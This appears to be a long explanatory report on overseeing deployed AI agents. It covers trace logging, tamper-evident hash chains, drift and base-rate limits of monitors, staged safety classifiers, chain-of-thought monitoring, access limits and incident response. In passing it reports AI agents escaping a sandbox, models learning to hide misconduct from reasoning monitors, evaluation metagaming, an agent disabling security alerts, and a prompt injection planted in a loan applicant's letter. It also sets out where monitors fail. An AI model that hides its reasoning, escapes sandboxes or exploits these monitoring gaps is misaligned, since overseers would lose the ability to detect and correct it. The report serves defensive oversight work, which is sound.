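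Some suppliers record part of this. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at the software company Elastic collects records from two Anthropic agents that run on employees' computers. Every event includes the employee's email address, and one type of event records whether a tool call ran automatically or after a user approved it. Cloudflare's *Tracing* describes spans for approvals in the company's own agent software.

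These records cover approval for a single step. If the £900 refund went ahead automatically, an investigator also needs to know which rule allowed it, who set the rule and when it took effect. The shop could add to each trace a field that points to a dated copy of the agent's permissions. OpenTelemetry permits additional fields, but another company's tools would not be able to interpret this one.

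### The case for visibility, and its dangers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller record of authority. It defines "visibility" as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how, and compares agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get it.

An identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent. It might be a line in the header of a request to a payment service, and it could identify a specific agent or only show that an agent is involved. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card", which could list the agent's goals, permissions and intended scope, the people responsible for it, and test results for the underlying model. A payment company could then refuse agents that don't meet its security standards. If the public reported a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier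 on the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

Real-time monitoring need not store any data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful messages without keeping a copy of the chat. This suits businesses that do not want a supplier to hold their confidential data, but it finds only problems that are recognisable immediately, such as a breach of a spending limit. With data from several agents, it could also detect group behaviour, such as prices moving together, which may be a sign of collusion.

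Activity logs help answer questions that come up later. In one of the paper's examples, a company gives an agent the ongoing job of screening CVs, conducting interviews and deciding whom to hire. Any bias may become clear only when someone looks at many companies together, so the logs may have to outlast the agent. If the user started a new agent with the old one's memory and task, an investigator would have to join the two logs.

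The privacy problem grows as agents become more useful. If people use agents for their letters, shopping and banking, information about the agents becomes nearly the same as information about the people. It is also easier to collect because the activity passes through a deployer, and Chan and colleagues warn that deployers or governments could abuse this access for surveillance. Deployers have no records of agents that people run on their own hardware or on rented machines. Chan and colleagues consider having cloud companies watch for very large deployments of this kind, which would extend oversight but also give those companies more information about their customers.

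They suggest collecting less where the risk is lower and possibly letting users' representatives decide who may use the data. They would also limit how detailed the records are and how many each party can see. A researcher might receive only totals, while an investigator might get one named person's log once an independent adjudicator agrees. The US futures regulator already does something similar when it collects identifying details about traders whose volume exceeds a set threshold.

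Chan and colleagues survey options without testing any of them, and they call for more work on the harms instead of immediate adoption. Their argument about authority has held up well, because the fields missing from the current trace format are close to what they wanted on the agent card.

### What full records cost

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day with 200 steps each, or two million steps. If each step takes up 5 KB, the company stores 10 GB a day. But a language model normally receives the whole conversation again at every call, including earlier tool results, and a simple recorder saves all of it every time. If the conversation takes up 400 KB at every step, the company stores 800 GB a day.

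Over six months, this comes to about 1.8 TB in the first case and 146 TB in the second. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing those amounts would cost roughly $37 and $2,900 a month. Services that make records searchable typically cost more than plain storage, and some limit the size of a single record.

Most of the 800 GB is repetition. If the context grew evenly to 400 KB over a task, logging all of it again at each model call would still take about 400 GB a day, whereas saving each new piece once would take only 4 GB on top of the 10 GB of step records. The company would then have to record which pieces went into each model call and in what order, because agent software sometimes shortens a long conversation to make it fit, and an investigator needs to know whether the crucial instruction was removed.

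The full records that Srikumar and Nguyen thought impractical for an onboarding agent would need little storage. If the bank processed 2,000 applications a week and recorded 200 steps of 5 KB for each, it would add 2 GB a week, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Stronger reasons to hesitate are that the records are full of passports and that people have to search and interpret them.

### Privacy and retention

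OpenTelemetry leaves instructions, inputs and outputs out of traces by default. Its reasons are storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. For example, engineers who check response times should not be able to read an applicant's bank statements.

A company that needs the content can put it directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to settings such as trials before launch. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference on the span. The bank's engineers could then see every trace, but only compliance staff could open the documents. OpenTelemetry also advises passing content to the separate store whether or not sampling keeps the trace. This is useful because a sampling decision made at the start of a step can't take into account how the step ends.

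Default recording settings vary between products, so a deployer has to check each one. Elastic monitors two Anthropic agents, Claude Code, which hides prompts and tool arguments by default, and Cowork, which includes full details. Cloudflare documents the same contrast between two agent frameworks. One stores no messages by default, while the other stores messages, instructions, arguments and results. A company that runs both frameworks with these defaults could have too little evidence about one agent and unintentionally accumulate personal data from the other.

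The bank also has to decide how long to keep the records. Complaints and frauds can surface long after the event, but the longer the bank keeps the records, the more time someone has to steal them or find a new use for them. Data-protection law restricts the storage of personal information, while other laws set minimum periods for keeping certain records. The bank needs to read suppliers' privacy promises carefully. In 2024, Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its "no-logging" arrangement, according to Chan and colleagues.

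A sensible compromise is to keep different parts of a trace for different lengths of time. The bank might keep the steps, times, model versions and permissions for several years, and letters and tool results for as long as complaints are likely. It could delete passport scans earlier where the law allows. When someone disputes a decision, the bank should suspend deletion for that case.

### Detecting altered records

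Records are weak evidence if the people or software they concern can change them. Write-once storage helps prevent this by accepting new records but blocking changes to old ones, or their deletion, until a set date. The bank then relies on whoever runs the storage. A hash chain provides a separate check by letting an outsider detect changes.

A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text to match. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint covers the new record and the previous fingerprint:

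h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, || means joining two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Suppose the bank's agent opens a file, gets a possible sanctions match and opens the account anyway. Someone later changes the second record from "possible match" to "no match". The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
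|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens file 4417 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Sanctions search result | b05a | e6d3 |
| 3. Agent opens the account | 29f4 | 81bc |

The third fingerprint differs even though nobody touched the third record, because it is computed partly from the second fingerprint. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the start will find the first mismatch at record 2.

Someone who controlled the whole log could change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, so the bank must keep the latest one where its own staff cannot change it. It could send one to its auditor each night. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes long, and the auditor does not have to receive any customer data. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking documents in this way in 1991, and from 1995 a company they founded printed a weekly fingerprint in the classified ads of *The New York Times*.

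The bank can delete a passport scan for privacy without breaking the hash chain if it keeps the scan in a separate store and puts only the scan's fingerprint in the record. Short, predictable items such as a date of birth can still be guessed, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all likely dates and compare them with the one in the record. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the item before computing its fingerprint, then deleting that number along with the item.

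Write-once storage and hash chains can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an action that was never logged. Numbering events can reveal some missing records. The Anthropic agents that Elastic monitors include a sequence number in each event, so an investigator who sees a jump from 40 to 42 knows to look for event 41. If the software never created an event for an action, the best evidence may be in another company's records.

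### Records split between companies

The shop that charged its customer twice had half of the evidence, and the payment company had the rest. Chan and colleagues expect this division. They think a deployer's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's own effects. Tool providers often have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse.

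Companies can link their records by passing a trace ID with each request. Cloudflare's gateway, for example, accepts a trace ID and the ID of the parent step from the customer's application, then adds a record of its own step to the customer's trace. Investigators can also use the links to see the order in which steps called one another, even if two companies' clocks differ by several seconds.

A shared identifier does not give either company the right to read the other's records. The shop might know exactly which payment record it needs and still have to wait for the payment company's lawyers. It is better for a deployer to agree in the contract what each side records, how long it keeps the records and how quickly it hands them over after an incident. Retention periods also need to match. If the payment company deletes its detailed logs after 30 days and the customer complains on day 45,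 the shop will have a complete trace of its own agent but no record of how the payment company handled the first charge.

Records can have further gaps when agents start other agents. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Cloudflare now records a sub-agent's work under the step that started it, but only if its software handles the hand-over. If the bank's agent sends a question to an outside document-checking service, and that service passes it to its own agent, the bank may see only a single tool call and a reply. For high-risk tasks, the bank should ask suppliers whether they use their own agents and whether they will pass the bank's trace ID to those agents.

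## Detecting harmful or unintended behaviour in the records

With 2,000 applications a week and 200 steps in each, the bank's onboarding agent produces 400,000 recorded steps a week. Staff can read only a tiny fraction of them, so software has to pick out the cases that staff should review. A simple query, such as "find every account that opened without a clear sanctions search", can detect a few of the harms on the bank's list, but most are much harder to find.

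*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two ways of finding intruders in computer records. Signature detection looks for patterns that someone has specified in advance, so it tends to miss new kinds of attack. Anomaly detection, which Anderson proposed in 1980, looks for unusual activity, so it has a chance of catching them. The bank's sanctions query is an example of signature detection. To catch failures that nobody predicted, the bank needs something closer to anomaly detection, which is difficult with AI agents because so much of their normal behaviour is unusual.

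### Why harmful behaviour is hard to recognise

The agent's output varies from run to run, so odd wording is weak evidence of a fault. If the agent mishandles a certain kind of file one time in 20, a single rerun of a suspicious case will look normal 95% of the time.

Some harm appears only across several steps. The agent might read one applicant's bank statement, draft a letter to another applicant and send it. Each step is part of its job, and only someone who compares the letter with the statement can see the fault. Checking every step separately also produces too many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 87% of harmless 200-step tasks. A monitor that follows whole sessions, like the one OpenAI added in July 2026, can assess the steps together.

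Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that anyone reviewing a flagged onboarding case has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. If two experienced compliance officers disagree on one case in ten, a monitor that always matches one officer's judgement will match the other's in only 90% of cases.

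Real failures are rare, so developers often test their monitors on staged ones. This works less well if models recognise the staging and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, reports that models especially prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would have expected. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in live use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its failure rates differed from those in live use.

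OpenAI also removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. Another model simulates the tool replies. This makes the tests more realistic, but an inconsistent tool reply can reveal that the setting is artificial, and newer models are better at noticing. A monitor's 95% detection rate on staged failures is therefore only a rough guide to how many real failures it will catch.

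### Testing for drift

Drift tests avoid some of these problems because they do not require anyone to know which decisions were right. They compare a system's recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. Banks have long used a measure called the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people whose records went into a credit model. Its formula is:

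PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

Here e_i is the share of cases in category i during the earlier period, a_i is the share now, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means the sum over all categories. The index is zero if no share has changed and grows as the current shares differ more from the earlier ones. The table shows the index for the identity documents that the bank's applicants upload, using invented figures.

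| Document | Share at launch | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| Driving licence | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| National identity card | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.272 |

A common rule of thumb in credit scoring treats a value below 0.1 as little change and a value above 0.25 as a large change, so the bank should investigate. The cause may be harmless, such as an advertising campaign aimed at foreign students. But the bank tested its agent on few identity cards before launch and should now test more.

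The same rule of thumb would miss the fall in referrals from 12% to 7%. If approvals rose from 80% to 85% at the same time and rejections stayed at 8%, the index would be only 0.03, even though the fall is almost certainly real. PSI measures the size of a shift, and the usual cut-offs don't account for the number of cases or how much the shift matters. The bank would do better to set a separate threshold for each quantity from its own past data.

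Software must sort letters and other free text into categories before they can be tested for drift. If the bank uses a language model to do this, an update to that model can look like drift in the agent. Drift tests also miss faults that have been there from the start. If the agent has wrongly rejected applicants with two surnames at the same rate since launch, the index for its decisions will stay near zero.

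### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a developer monitors a million sessions, and ten of them are harmful. The monitor flags 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor will raise 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is true. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person more than 20 working weeks.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

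P(harmful | alarm) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of sessions that are harmful), d is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. In the example, b is so small that f largely determines the result. Raising d to 100% would add only half a true alarm on average, while halving f would remove 5,000 false alarms.

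Axelsson found the same problem in computer security. He imagined a small office network that writes a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. At that rate, if it caught only 70% of the intrusions, about 58% of its alarms would still be real. He believed that an officer who saw many false alarms would soon ignore all of them. His evidence came from studies of power stations and other industrial plants, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection.

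Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. Monitoring AI agents probably involves the same problem, because a long task adds hundreds of mostly harmless steps to the records.

Base rates are much less of a problem when failures are common. If 50 of the bank's latest 1,000 rejections were wrong, a monitor with the same error rates would find about 47 of them and raise about ten false alarms. A monitor that detects wrongful rejections well could therefore be useless for detecting a one-in-100,000 data leak.

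A second check can help with rare harms. Suppose the developer sends every alarm from the million sessions to a second, equally accurate monitor, and the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. About 9 of the true alarms and 100 of the false ones would remain. One alarm in 12 would be real, and a reviewer could check them all in little more than a day. However, the two monitors together would miss about one harmful session in ten, whereas one monitor alone would miss one in 20.

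In practice, the two monitors' mistakes are often related. A novelist who asks how a character might poison someone, or a nurse who asks about overdoses, could set off both. If the second monitor flagged 30% of the first monitor's false alarms, 3,000 would remain instead of 100. Monitors are especially likely to share mistakes if their developers trained them on the same examples or built them from similar models.

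*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from Anthropic. Constitutional Classifiers are models that detect and block attempts to get dangerous information, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations that it generates from a written list of what is and is not allowed. The paper compares two such classifiers with a probe, which is a small calculation on the internal activity of the model that answers the user.

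They scored about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. The two classifiers' rankings of the exchanges were more similar to each other than to the probe's. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attempts than combining the two classifiers, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. This is good evidence that different methods miss different cases, but weaker evidence about false alarms, because testers had designed all the exchanges to elicit harmful information.

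### Staged review and its cost

A developer that uses staged review, as Anthropic does, runs an expensive check only on what a cheap one flags. The average cost per session is:

C = c1 + p·c2

Here c1 is the cost of the cheap check, c2 is the cost of the expensive check, and p is the share of sessions sent on to the expensive check. The cheap check can have many false positives, because its flags lead only to a closer look, but it must have few misses, because the expensive check never receives the sessions it doesn't flag.

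Anthropic's original classifier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for users' messages and the model's answers. Its developers estimated its computing cost from the lengths of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges on the company's chat service. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

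Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was more reliable than the older system but used 50% more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues added a model about a third of the size to screen exchanges before they reached a newer version of the classifier. The smaller model passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the smaller one uses 1/3, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The smaller model accounts for 77% of this, so further savings had to come mainly from the first stage.

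The final version's first stage is a probe that reuses calculations the guarded model makes anyway, so c1 is almost zero. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so the average compute is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous figure. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and say the new system uses 3.5% as much compute as the old one.

Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the paper's figures, as 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The same classifiers would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Anthropic's estimate also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate of 20% for monitoring agents, which involves reading long sessions and investigating suspicious ones.

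The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the old and new systems side by side, their version of the old system refused only 0.073% of live traffic. On that comparison, refusals fell by about a third.

The evidence that the new system is harder to defeat is weaker than the evidence on its cost. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. If the new system were as easy to defeat as the old one, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent and equally skilled.

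*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes similar staged checks at other developers and notes that nearly every gain in efficiency makes something else worse. At OpenAI, for example, small classifiers choose which difficult cases to send to a safety model that reasons at length. This model sometimes runs separately from the main service so that users do not have to wait, but it may then finish too late to stop a harmful answer.

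Safeguards that block a model's actions have a different disadvantage. OpenAI points out that they limit what the company can learn about how the model would have behaved without them.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a four-layer system for monitoring the company's own agents. OpenAI expanded it after its agents escaped a sandbox that July. The layers have different purposes:

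- Screening uses probes to find possibly worrying activity cheaply. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if many of the alarms are false.
- In model review, a language model examines an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- For investigation, another AI agent reconstructs what happened from a longer stretch of the records.
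- Comparison with other telemetry checks the agent's records against evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs. OpenAI does this for sensitive work.

NDTV Profit reports that the investigation layer has separate security and alignment investigators. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need immediate action, and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. This division is sensible because on-call staff and researchers need different thresholds for which cases they receive. Someone on call at night will soon lose patience with odd but harmless cases that a researcher has time to review.

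Comparing the agent's account of a task with telemetry is the best protection against related mistakes by the model reviewer and the investigator. If both rely on that account and it is misleading, both could make the same mistake. A network log comes from a different system, so it can show that a computer connected to an outside address even if the connection isn't mentioned in the conversation.

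The system still produces many false alarms. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the October post, says these false alarms prevent the company from keeping urgent alerts active around the clock for all its work. It also reports that monitors built on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models. OpenAI acknowledges that it wrote the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind, which explains part of the difference. The post gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't estimate how many harmful sessions the system misses.

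### Random samples

In a staged system, activity that the first check misses may get no further review, so OpenAI sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

If n sessions are harmful and each has an independent chance s of entering the sample, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

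1 − (1 − s)^n

A 1% random sample has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including at least one of 100 harmful sessions. If there are only ten harmful sessions, the chance is under 10%. A 5% sample raises these chances to more than 99% and about 40%. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to catch a particular rare failure, but it is a fairly good way to discover a whole type of failure that the first check overlooks.

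The reviewer also has to recognise the failure. If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful sessions in the sample, the effective value of s is halved, and the 63% falls to about 39%.

A sample with no failures is easy to overinterpret. If reviewers check 3,000 random sessions and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, but that still allows for nearly 1,000 harmful sessions in a million.

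Random samples can also require more review than alarms. In the example with a million sessions, a 5% sample would contain about 50,000 sessions, five times the number of false alarms. A developer can have a language model review that many, but human reviewers would need a much smaller sample.

### Studying usage without reading every conversation

A reviewer who reads random sessions will see private conversations, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. With Clio, Anthropic tries to learn from usage without having staff read individual chats. A model first briefly summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio then removes groups with too few people or conversations, and staff study the rest.

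Analysing conversations together can reveal patterns that are hard to see in any single one. One request for a product review looks ordinary, but near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts may be a spam operation. Staff do not need to know in advance what they are looking for, which is especially useful when the risks are new.

However, the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare events. Clio might put ten harmful sessions on ten different subjects into ten large, harmless groups, or remove them because they don't fit any group. The summaries can also mislead, because a model may describe a conversation by what the user claimed to be doing.

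An average can hide harm to a few people even when it covers a large group. Suppose the bank's agent normally rejects 8% of applicants, and 40 of its 2,000 weekly applicants have two surnames. After an update, it begins to reject half of those 40. The overall rejection rate would rise only from 8% to about 8.8%, a change close to the normal weekly variation. The bank would notice the problem quickly if someone thought to compare rejection rates by type of name.

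*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another way to find unexpected failures, which is to have reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) analyse how users respond to an AI system. A user who writes "I told you not to delete that" has pointed out a failure that the developer may never have considered. The method depends on the user noticing the failure. An applicant who gets a polite rejection from the bank usually can't tell that the agent misread her payslip.

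Privacy also limits the monitoring of individual sessions. OpenAI monitors some customers' use of its most capable models with a version of its four-layer system, but NDTV Profit reports that this version does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Some customers also have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data, and Diario TI reports that this can limit the context available to the monitor.

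### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before or between their actions. This helps monitors because an action often looks the same whatever the reason for it. If the bank's agent rejects an applicant, its reasoning may show whether it rejected her because of a mismatched address or an assumption about her nationality. Reasoning can also reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring agents' reasoning for this purpose.

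It can also help investigators distinguish a misunderstanding from deception. OpenAI describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages included monitoring notifications. The company needs to respond in either case, but a misunderstood instruction needs a different fix from deliberate concealment.

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete or may not reflect what determined its behaviour. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

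Training can make a model harder to monitor. If developers lower a model's score during reinforcement learning whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to stop mentioning the misconduct and continue with it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed this. The company now leaves the score unchanged when a monitor flags an attempt and keeps the attempt in the training data. Training may therefore continue to reward the flagged behaviour, but OpenAI accepts this to avoid teaching the model to hide the behaviour.

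Newer models may be harder to monitor even with this precaution. OpenAI says that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, according to Diario TI. The company has warned that if this trend continues in later models, it could lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. This makes an innocent-looking chain of thought less reassuring, although it does not show that Astra regularly hides its intentions.

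OpenAI now measures monitorability during training as well as before release. It also relies on protections that work whatever the model writes, such as sandboxes and training without live internet access. OpenAI has auditor agents search for situations where a model misbehaves, then uses the findings to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour.

The probes in the screening layer are another option, since they use the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues got good results with probes when screening for requests for dangerous information, but they had thousands of labelled examples of those requests. Developers have far fewer examples of an agent pursuing an aim of its own, and they can't be sure that a probe trained on staged cases will detect a real one.

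## Access limits, alerts and the power to stop a system

An alert protects people only if someone has the means and authority to act on it in time. If a monitor flags the bank's onboarding agent at two in the morning and the only person who can suspend it is asleep, the agent keeps running until she wakes up. Access limits reduce how often someone has to intervene, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have.

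### Which users get which capabilities

A developer can release most of a model's abilities to everyone and restrict the dangerous ones to people it has vetted. This suits computer security, where an engineer testing her employer's servers and a criminal probing someone else's may type the same request. A classifier can't distinguish the two from the request alone, but a developer that has checked the engineer's identity and employer has more evidence that her request is legitimate.

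OpenAI uses this approach for the cyber functions of its model GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* gives an idea of what such a level means. Its highest cyber tier covers models that can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The public version of Astra, released in September, refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak.

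Vetting also lowers the base rate of harmful users. Suppose one in 1,000 people who want the full cyber functions intends harm, and the vetting admits 95% of the honest applicants and 5% of the harmful ones. About one in 19,000 of the people admitted would then intend harm. The developer can relax the filters that refuse legitimate security work, but it will be even harder to build monitors whose alarms are mostly true.

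The main weakness of vetting is that it checks a person or company at one moment. An employee may later lend out her account, or a thief may take it over, so the developer still needs to monitor vetted users. Some vetted users may also have the strictest confidentiality agreements, which would leave the developer with the least information about how its most powerful service is used. Strict vetting can also hinder defenders, since a small hospital's only IT technician may find it harder to qualify than a large security firm.

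User tiers work only while people must go through the developer to use the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the developer's filters or monitors. OpenAI's framework therefore lists encryption, detailed logging and approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased weights.

### What an agent may touch

Under the principle of least privilege, the bank already denies its agent access to existing customers' balances. It can narrow access further by limiting the agent to one application at a time. The agent could then read file 4417 while working on it, but none of the other 1,999 files that arrive the same week.

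Software presents a credential, such as a password or a digital key, to prove that it is allowed to use a service. If the agent's credential lasts 90 days and someone steals it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. If the credential lasts 20 minutes, the average falls to 10 minutes. The agent can request a new credential for each application, and the bank can stop issuing them once it suspects a problem.

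OpenAI has been reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force whether or not a task needs them. It also puts several barriers around models in training. According to OpenAI, sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and outer network limits cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a more demanding test than a checklist, but it can only find weaknesses that those models can find.

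Cerbos' *The kill switch that never got pressed* argues for tying an agent's authority to a single task and checking that authority at every call. If someone withdraws it mid-task, the agent's next call fails. A company could also disable one tool for all its agents, for example after learning of a flaw in a service they use. Cerbos sells authorisation software, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but these narrower controls are a useful alternative to shutting everything down. Staff will hesitate less to disable one tool for an hour than to close the bank's whole onboarding service.

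Very narrow permissions can backfire. If the agent keeps failing because it lacks access it needs, the product team will be tempted to give it broad access. The bank should log each extension of the agent's permissions, with a reason and an end date, and treat repeated requests for more access as a sign that the bank has described the task badly.

### On whose authority an agent acts

When an AI agent at an online shop refunds £900, the payment company may see only a valid credential from the shop. In that case, it can't tell whether an employee or an agent asked for the refund, or whether a manager had set a lower limit.

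Much of the web already handles a simpler version of this problem with a standard called OAuth 2.0. When someone lets a travel app read her calendar, the calendar service gives the app a token, a digital pass used instead of her password. The token allows only certain actions, such as reading but not deleting, and usually expires. OAuth was designed for apps that largely follow steps their programmers set in advance, but an AI agent may choose its own steps and pass part of the work to another agent.

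*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving who a user is. One token identifies the user, a second identifies and describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do. At the shop, the delegation token might allow refunds of up to £100 on orders from the past month. The payment company could check all three tokens and refuse the £900 refund. It would also have evidence of who had authorised the agent, which the current trace format leaves out.

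People usually give agents instructions in ordinary language, which can leave out important limits. For example, "deal with the unhappy customers" sets no limit on refunds. South and colleagues suggest translating such instructions into precise permissions that people can inspect and software can enforce. A language model could draft the translation, but someone should review it, because every service would enforce any mistake in it.

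Even a perfect token shows only that the agent had permission, so a £90 refund to a customer who invented her complaint would pass every check. If services also accept a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, the agent may keep its access until then, even after a manager has withdrawn its authority.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The centre asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate access to them and connect their actions to a responsible person. The paper proposed a demonstration, so the bank could not use it as a finished standard.

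### From a flag to a decision

Suppose the bank's agent requests an existing customer's balance. The access rules block the request and trigger an alert. Software then rates the alert's severity. One blocked request might be rated medium, while 50 in a minute, or a single request that got through, would be critical.

The severity level and the type of problem determine who receives the alert. This one should go to the security staff on call, because the onboarding team is better able to judge wrongful rejections than a possible attack. The alert should include the trace, the agent's version and a list of what the agent can still access, since finding these may take a reviewer ten minutes.

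The reviewer discovers that the applicant's letter contains an instruction addressed to the agent. She can pause the application, take away one of the agent's tools or suspend the agent. She pauses the application and searches for the same wording in other letters. If she finds it in 30 of them, she should be able to suspend the agent without waiting for a director's approval. It makes sense to let one person on call stop an agent but require a second person's approval to restart it, because an unnecessary pause is usually easier to correct than a missed attack.

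OpenAI has a similar incident process. Alerts can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Its framework refers to an internal response plan for deciding whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Investigators then look for the root cause and assess the extent of the harm.

OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. Under the company's rule, they pause the activity unless they can show within half an hour that the alert is false. Without this rule, a tired responder with ambiguous evidence would probably let an expensive training run continue.

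In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for long tasks that can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue. The user often understands the task better than a security team would, but also wants it finished. This arrangement is therefore better for catching misunderstandings than for cases where the user may be the problem.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. Companies that sell security tools publish many surveys about it, but the findings of independent research are more complicated.

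*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, and 21 interviews. Participants described high rates of false alarms. Many were what the paper calls benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects the activity it was set to find, but there is a legitimate explanation. For example, the bank's agent might suddenly read 300 old files in an hour because compliance ordered a re-check. Access to the compliance team's calendar might remove that alarm, but a more accurate detector would not. The study relies on analysts' own accounts, so it can't show how many real attacks they missed because of the false alarms.

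In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, Layman and Roden (2023) had participants judge whether simulated security alarms were true or false. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were. The group with more false alarms was 40% slower at the median, and its precision (the share of alarms it called true that were true) was 47% lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they recognised.

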